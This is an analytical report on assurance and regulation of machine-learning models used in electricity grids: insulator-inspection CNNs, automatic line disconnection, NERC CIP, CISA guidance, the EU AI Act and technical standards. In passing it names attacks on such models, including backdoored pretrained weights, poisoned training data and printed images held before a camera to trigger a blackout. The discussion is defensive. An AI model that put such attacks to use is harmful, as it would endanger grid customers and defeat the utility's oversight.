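| Reviewers confirm at least 96% of the damage flagged | They confirmed 198 of 200 known defects slipped into their queue | The known defects are as hard to recognize as new ones; the workload stays the same | Reviewers grow careless between checks |
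| Most unsuitable photographs go to a person | The detector rejected 460 of 500 foggy, dark or snowy pictures | Future bad pictures resemble these | About 8% still reach the model |
| Nobody has altered the model, photographs or results | Signed files, access logs and a monthly comparison of results with original photographs | The signing keys and original photographs are secure | A dishonest insider, or a backdoor in the pretrained weights |
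| A miss is unlikely to cause immediate harm | An insulator string can usually hold with one broken cap; relays are independent of the model; inspections are yearly | The damage doesn't spread quickly | A fallen wire starts a fire before the relay trips |

The first two rows support the 90% figure, because 0.95 × 0.96 is about 91%. Each lower limit has 95% confidence, so the two together have at least 90% confidence. Testing the whole process on the same defects would give stronger evidence, since the defects that the model finds may not be equally easy for reviewers.

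If the lines have 500 damaged insulators, the model could miss 50 and still meet the claim. If 2% of damaged insulators fail before the next inspection, as assumed earlier, those misses would lead to about one failure per inspection cycle. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on the alternative. If the previous helicopter inspections found 80% of the damage, they missed 100 damaged insulators, which would lead to about two failures. Some failures could do much more harm than the average, so people at the utility examine every photograph of lines that cross dry grassland, whatever the model's output.

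No row relies on adversarial training or a certificate. Either might make the image files harder to attack, but the intruder in this case could more easily delete an entry from the results. The monthly comparison addresses both kinds of attack.

The case should also list what would invalidate it, such as a new camera, a new model version, a different insulator design or a drop in the reviewers' score. After any of these, people would go back to checking every photograph until the utility had repeated the affected tests.

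### If the model could switch off the line

If the utility then installed fixed cameras and wanted the same model to disconnect a line when it detects a broken insulator, almost none of the evidence above would be enough to justify this use.

False alarms are the most obvious problem. A camera that takes a picture every minute makes 525,600 decisions a year. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, it would disconnect its line more than 10,000 times. At a rate of one in a million, a hundred such cameras would still cause about 53 false disconnections a year. Requiring several pictures in a row to show a fault would help less than one might expect, because a shadow or a spider can stay on the lens for hours. The system would need confirmation from a different kind of evidence, such as an abnormal current.

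The safe action would also be harder to identify. Stewart and colleagues argue that a temporary loss of power is better than a wildfire or a death, and Californian utilities shut off lines in dangerous winds for this reason. That rule is sound when those are the alternatives, but an outage can also kill someone who depends on medical equipment at home, or stop the pumps that supply firefighters with water. The assurance case would need limits on both wrong disconnections and missed defects, and an explanation of how the utility chose them.

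An attacker would gain much more from fooling the model. Someone could black out a neighbourhood by holding a printed picture of a broken insulator in front of the camera, without breaking into any network. The utility would have to test printed patterns, replayed video and false measurements against the complete system, using testers who know how its defences work. It would also need hardware-in-the-loop tests, a long period in shadow mode and new tests after every update.

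A person can approve the action only if there is enough time. An operator has minutes to look at the picture when an insulator is cracked but holding, and should make the decision. If a wire is already falling, only an automatic device is fast enough, and a camera that takes one picture a minute is too slow to help.

Where the model acts automatically, separate equipment should limit what it can do. A simple controller, with no learned model and no shared password, could block any command to disconnect more than one line at a time, or any line whose loss would overload another. The existing relays would keep their own measurements and connection to the breaker, so they would still trip the line if the model missed a fault. In a more cautious design, the model could not open the breaker and could only switch the relay to a more sensitive setting. That setting causes more false trips, but the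 relay would still have to measure an abnormal current before disconnecting anyone.

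## Laws, standards and official guidance

As of October 2026, neither US nor EU grid-security rules require a utility to measure how often its CNN is wrong. Most of these rules concern the computers that run the model. A utility can fully comply with a rule that requires passwords and security updates on a server even if the model on that server misses half the cracked insulators.

A regulator can fine a utility that breaks a binding rule. A technical standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and official guidance is only advice.

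### Fifteen minutes to cause harm

NERC writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which become mandatory in the United States once FERC approves them. They protect the *bulk power system*, meaning the larger power stations and the transmission network. They don't cover local distribution, so they don't apply to a model that inspects neighbourhood poles.

To find out which systems the standards cover, a utility first identifies computers whose loss, degradation or misuse would adversely affect grid equipment within 15 minutes, the definition printed in the Federal Register (2013). A computer that meets this definition counts even if it has a backup.

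The utility then groups these computers into systems and rates each system as low, medium or high impact, according to the equipment it serves. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), this rating determines which CIP standards apply. NERC's draft *CIP-002-7* (2021) calls the rating criteria "bright-line" because they are fixed thresholds. For example, a power station of 1,500 megawatts or more at one site and a 500-kilovolt substation are both normally medium impact. The control centres that run large areas are high impact. The rest of the bulk system is low impact and has far fewer requirements.

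NERC's *CIP-002-8*, which FERC approved in March 2026, requires a senior manager to approve the list at least every 15 months. A vendor's update could turn an advisory model into an automatic one between approvals, so the utility should repeat the assessment whenever a model's output goes to a new destination.

FERC describes the CIP standards as results-based and says they "do not specify a technology or method". A computer that meets the 15-minute test is therefore subject to them whether it runs a CNN or a simple threshold. The standards set no limit on how often either method may be wrong.

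### Two models under the same test

A utility might send drone photographs to a vendor's cloud service, where a CNN looks for cracked insulators. An insulator with a missed crack may hold for months, and a week-long outage of the service would delay some repairs by a week. Neither failure would affect the grid within 15 minutes, so the standards cover neither the model nor the vendor's server. The 15-minute test is meant for sudden threats to the bulk grid, so it excludes this use even though a missed crack could, at worst, lead to a deadly wildfire.

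Separate CIP requirements protect information that could help someone break into a covered system. A photograph of a control cabinet with network addresses on its labels might count, but one of an insulator normally would not. According to Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud*, a revision that took effect on 1 January 2024 removed three requirements that had unintentionally kept such information out of the cloud. A utility can now store it there but still has to control who sees it.

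A control room might run a classifier that uses PMU data to warn of instability. If operators would act on the warning within minutes, a wrong answer could harm the grid within the 15-minute limit, so the standards cover the classifier's computer. If the classifier only labels events for the next morning's report, it does not meet the 15-minute criterion. The standards may still cover it if it shares a protected network with medium- or high-impact systems, because an intruder could use it to reach those systems.

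For a covered classifier in a large control centre, the utility must restrict logins, install security updates, record software changes and check that updates come from the vendor. These duties would make it harder for an intruder to replace the model file. They would not expose a backdoor already in the file when the vendor signed it, because nothing requires the utility to find out how the vendor trained the weights.

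A covered classifier is also difficult to run in the cloud because, according to Energy Central, the people who drafted the original definitions considered only on-site systems. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a parallel "100-series" of standards that NERC is exploring, which would suit cloud and third-party systems better. FERC has already dealt with a related problem in *Order No. 919; Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), which approved 11 modified standards for virtual machines. Many models run on these software "computers", several of which share one physical machine.

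### Near the bottom of NERC's list

NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) ranks 22 security risks to the grid. Supply-chain attacks come first, and the targeting of AI tools comes 21st, ahead of only "regulatory lag", the risk that rules fall behind technology.

NERC scored each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood, impact and the strength of existing protection. AI tools and weak security at low-impact sites both scored 3.33 for impact and 2.29 for protection, but AI tools scored 2.25 for likelihood and weak security scored 3.75. That difference alone put weak security 12th and AI tools 21st. Likelihood depended partly on past incidents, so AI's low rank reflects the lack of known attacks on grid models and is a poor guide to how bad a successful attack would be.

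The industry survey that informed the ranking placed AI 18th. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), a presentation for NERC, reports that 43 of the survey's 88 responses indicated fatigue with the number of risks. Respondents tired of a long list may not have thought hard about the order of its last few entries. NERC treats the scores as rough indicators of high, medium or low risk.

NERC also matched the risks to 16 kinds of control and found only one for attacks on AI tools, better playbooks for responding to incidents. This seems too pessimistic. In NERC's own example, a poisoned dataset makes automatic voltage equipment switch back and forth until customers lose power. Two of the other controls, supply-chain checks and protection of the training data, could help prevent that.

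None of the roadmap's recommendations is specific to AI. The most urgent, which fit the known attacks on grids, are multi-factor login for remote access to low-impact systems, encryption of control data that crosses public networks, and faster work on cloud rules. Buchanan reports that work on all three was under way by July 2026.

A more important finding for AI is that most of the grid's operational technology now lies outside medium- and high-impact coverage. Suppose fifteen solar farms of 100 megawatts each run copies of one control model. A single power station with their combined output of 1,500 megawatts would be medium impact, but each farm is normally low impact. If all the copies make the same mistake, the grid could lose 1,500 megawatts at once. NERC makes a similar argument about coordinated attacks on low-impact sites, though not about shared models.

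FERC approved stronger rules for low-impact systems in March 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). According to NERC, the new rules suggest but don't require multi-factor login at these sites.

### Federal frameworks

Other US federal work on AI in critical infrastructure consists mainly of voluntary frameworks. Much of it began with an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

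Under that order, the Energy Department published an assessment in April 2024 that distinguished between accidental failures of AI, attacks on AI, hostile uses of AI and compromised supply chains. The department also asked for outside views. NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, from the same month, suggested that AI could adjust protection settings automatically and called AI a "known emerging risk". NERC disclosed that it compiled its list of AI uses from public sources, including some AI-generated information, so the list is weak evidence that those uses would work. The consequence ranking by Stewart and colleagues, from one of the department's laboratories, is later and more detailed.

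The Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework in November 2024 that divides responsibility among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and governments. It recommends that developers evaluate their models and operators monitor them, so it covers the models as well as the computers that run them.

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework also covers the model. It describes how an organization can identify, measure and manage an AI system's risks, but sets no minimum that a system must meet. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of a "Cyber AI Profile", which applies its widely used Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. A utility that already follows the Cybersecurity Framework could add these measures without creating a separate programme.

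### The joint guidance of December 2025

The most detailed official advice on AI in operational technology is the guidance that CISA published on 3 December 2025 with Australia's cyber agency and seven other agencies. It has four principles:

- Understand AI, including its particular risks and how to develop it securely.
- Consider whether AI is the right choice for the task in the OT environment.
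- Establish governance and assurance, including testing.
- Embed oversight and failsafe practices.

The agencies recommend that operators push data out of the operational technology (OT) network to the model, preferably through a one-way connection, instead of giving the model lasting access to the network. An intruder who took over the model's server could then corrupt its answers but couldn't use the connection to reach a breaker. This arrangement suits a classifier that advises people but can't work for a controller, which needs to send commands back.

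Operators should also require vendors to disclose what AI a product contains, where the model runs and what parts it is made of. A vendor that finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action should tell its customers. This goes further than ordinary notices about software flaws, because a model can give dangerous advice even when its code has no bugs. The agencies also suggest negotiating the right to switch off AI features and asking whether the product can work without a constant internet connection.

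Testing should begin on equipment built for tests and move to realistic non-production systems, including hardware in the loop, before the model is used with live equipment. Operators should set performance thresholds below which they return to a non-AI system. They should also compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events, as in the earlier example, where four out of five inspection alarms were false.

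CISA and its partners advise keeping a person involved in critical decisions and limiting AI's active control of equipment without human involvement. They write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They don't extend that warning to CNNs, but they caution that problems with any AI that directly controls equipment can escalate before operators notice.

Some of the guidance is less careful. Its worked example is a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. It sets targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% better equipment effectiveness, but none for the share of failures the model must catch. The only risk it names is that the utility might replace equipment too early, although a generator failing without warning is surely worse.

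The agencies also suggest that operators with mature processes could move from fixed safety limits to anomaly detection. Operators would be safer keeping the fixed limits and adding anomaly detection to them, for the same reasons as with the bad-data test.

The agencies acknowledge that current international standards for AI are "broadly aligned" to IT environments. An office system can often restart after an error, but a relay must operate correctly within a fraction of a second. The agencies also acknowledge that AI may not meet the safety standards infrastructure requires, and that it is unclear whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for OT. All of the guidance is voluntary.

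### Safety components under the EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act is the main binding law that covers the model itself. Its strictest duties for infrastructure apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended as a *safety component* in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water.

A safety component either performs a safety function or would endanger people or property if it failed. The Act's introductory recitals, which guide courts but don't bind them, narrow this for infrastructure to systems that directly protect people, property or the infrastructure itself but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. Their examples are water-pressure monitors and data-centre fire-alarm controls.

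Under this wording, the developer of a model that runs a grid automatically might argue that it isn't a safety component because the grid needs it to function, even though the model could do more damage than a pressure monitor. The binding definition should rule out this argument if the model's failure would endanger people, but it would be better not to leave the point to a court.

Components meant only for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. This exclusion is reasonable for software that sends an alert to a security team, but harder to defend for a cyberattack detector beside a relay, like the one Khaw and colleagues tested, if the detector can block a trip when it classifies a current measurement as false. A false alarm during a real fault would then leave a dangerous line live.

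The table compares how the US and EU rules would probably apply to four models.

| Model | NERC's CIP standards | High-risk duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud tool that finds cracked insulators | Don't apply | Arguable; the model protects the line only through the crews who repair it |
| Control-room classifier that warns of instability | Cover the computer if operators act within minutes | Probably apply if the warning directly protects equipment or people |
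| Intruder detector in a large control centre | Cover the computer | Don't apply if it serves only cybersecurity |
| Smoke camera that protects a power line | Probably don't apply | Probably apply, since it resembles a fire alarm |

A developer can also avoid the high-risk duties by showing, with documented reasoning, that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a person to assess. The vendor of an inspection tool might make this argument, but it would be weak if nobody looks at the photographs in which the model finds no defect.

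The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The developer must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured. The system must cope with errors and faults, with a backup if necessary. If the system keeps learning in use, the developer must limit the risk that its biased outputs become its training data. The Act also names poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality as threats that developers must address where appropriate.

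These duties correspond closely to the attacks that researchers have demonstrated on grid models, but the Act sets no minimum recall and no limit on how much the output may change. For infrastructure, the developer normally checks its own compliance without an outside body, so a weak test could go unchallenged until a regulator asked for the records or something went wrong.

A utility that buys a high-risk system must also assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its operation and keep its logs for at least six months. If the utility gives an ordinary product a new, high-risk purpose, it takes on the developer's duties. Connecting an inspection model to a breaker could have this effect.

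None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, which entered into force on 27 July according to The National Law Review, postponed those for infrastructure to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards meant to define "appropriate" weren't ready. Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A controller installed in November 2027 could therefore run for 15 years without becoming subject to them.

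### NIS2 and the electricity code

Two other EU laws already apply to many electricity companies, mainly covering their computers, suppliers and procedures. NIS2 is a 2022 directive on cybersecurity in essential sectors, which each member state puts into national law. It requires companies to manage risks, control access, prepare for emergencies and consider their suppliers' security. After a significant incident, a company has 24 hours to send an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification and a month for a final report.

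NIS2 would apply to a theft of model weights or an intrusion into the server that holds inspection results. Its general duty to manage risk could also cover poisoned training data, but a company could comply without running any adversarial tests. If fog hides a fire from a smoke camera, nobody has compromised the system's security, so the missed detection would probably not be a reportable incident.

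The electricity cybersecurity code, in force since June 2024, applies to cross-border power flows. Authorities identify the companies whose disruption could do the most harm to cross-border electricity, and these companies then work out which systems support their critical business processes. Those systems could include a forecasting model whose errors build up over hours. The US test would miss such a model because it considers only what a computer could do within 15 minutes. The code's controls concern security, however, so a forecast that is badly wrong because of unusual weather would not by itself breach them.

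Once its reporting duties start, the AI Act will require developers to report within two days any serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure that their high-risk systems cause, even if no intruder was involved. This will cover some failures that the cybersecurity laws leave out, but not near misses.

### What the technical standards add

Engineers have mature standards for industrial cybersecurity and for safety, and a much newer one for the security of AI.

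| Standard | Main question | Does it cover the model? |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443 | Can an intruder get into the industrial system? | Only as software on a computer |
| IEC 61508 | Will the safety function work when needed? | In principle, but it was written for conventional hardware and software |
| ETSI TS 104 223 | Did people build and run the AI system securely? | Yes, including its data and weights |

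IEC 62443 divides a plant into zones with controlled connections between them. It defines four security levels, from protection against casual misuse to protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources. An inspection server and a relay could be in different zones at different levels. Separating them this way would help keep an intruder out of the model, but a zone's security level doesn't measure how easily a printed pattern could fool a camera inside it.

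IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, has four safety integrity levels. For a function that operates only occasionally, level 1 allows between 1 failure in 100 and 1 in 10 of the times it is needed, and level 2 between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. A CNN with 95% recall misses 1 case in 20, which seems to put it in level 1.

That comparison is misleading, because the standard also requires evidence about how people designed and verified the software. Engineers can trace each requirement of a conventional program to the code that carries it out, but nobody can do this for millions of learned weights. Test results can't easily replace this evidence, since level 2 would take at least 300 or so independent, realistic cases without a failure. IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at level 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, discusses how to combine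 AI with functional safety but contains no requirements that a product could meet.

Leaving the safety function to a conventional relay that the CNN can't override also helps, because then only the relay has to meet the strict requirements.

CISA and its partners list ETSI's baseline among the leading technical standards for AI. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal and include protecting training data, documenting and testing models, and monitoring their behaviour. The baseline would require a vendor to keep many of the records that a utility needs to check for poisoning. But it is a general security standard and doesn't set figures for a relay's response time or an insulator model's recall, so a utility would have to write those into its own contract.

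### Whether models need rules of their own

The main argument for binding rules on models is that existing law can leave their behaviour unchecked. A utility can satisfy every CIP requirement without knowing its model's recall, and those standards don't apply to inspection models. Binding rules could also give small utilities access to training records that vendors might refuse to share.

A utility acting alone may also have too little reason to check a shared model. Suppose 30 utilities use one vendor's product, a hidden flaw would cost each an expected $100,000, and a thorough examination costs $1 million. No single utility would pay for the examination, although their combined expected loss is $3 million. A rule requiring the vendor to commission one independent examination would solve this. The utilities could share the cost voluntarily, but each would be tempted to let the others pay.

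One argument for relying on existing duties is that basic security should come first. Known attackers have used exposed logins and unprotected controllers, and many low-impact sites still lack basic protection. An engineer who spends a month documenting a model that only gives advice can't spend that month closing remote connections. Utilities also already have strong reasons to prevent fires and outages, since courts and regulators can make them pay for the damage.

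Detailed rules could also delay useful tools. In NERC's example of regulatory lag, a utility cancels a cloud security product while it waits for guidance, then fails to notice an intruder for more than 200 days. NERC ranked this risk last, so it is not a strong reason to avoid all regulation, but a badly written rule could similarly delay a model that finds more cracks than people do.

A legal minimum for accuracy would be especially hard to write. If the law required a recall of at least 90%, the network that Zhang and colleagues tested would pass on one group of unfamiliar towers and fail on another, so vendors would have a reason to choose easy towers for the test.

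These objections are persuasive against a single accuracy figure for all models, but much weaker against duties based on what a system's output can do. A regulator could require an independent limit and a tested fallback for any automatic system that can disconnect a large amount of power, whether it uses a CNN or hand-written rules. This rule would avoid arguments over what counts as AI. It would also cover fifteen small plants running the same control program, if the regulator counted the total megawatts a shared fault could affect, not the megawatts at each site.

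For models that only advise people, a duty to disclose and report would cost less than a duty to pass a fixed test. Vendors would tell customers about training sources, known weaknesses and significant updates. Utilities would report serious misses, even without a break-in, and include the model version and original input. NERC ranks attacks on AI low partly because it has so few incidents to judge from. Without such reports, regulators would find it hard to tell whether attacks on models are rare or usually go unrecognized.
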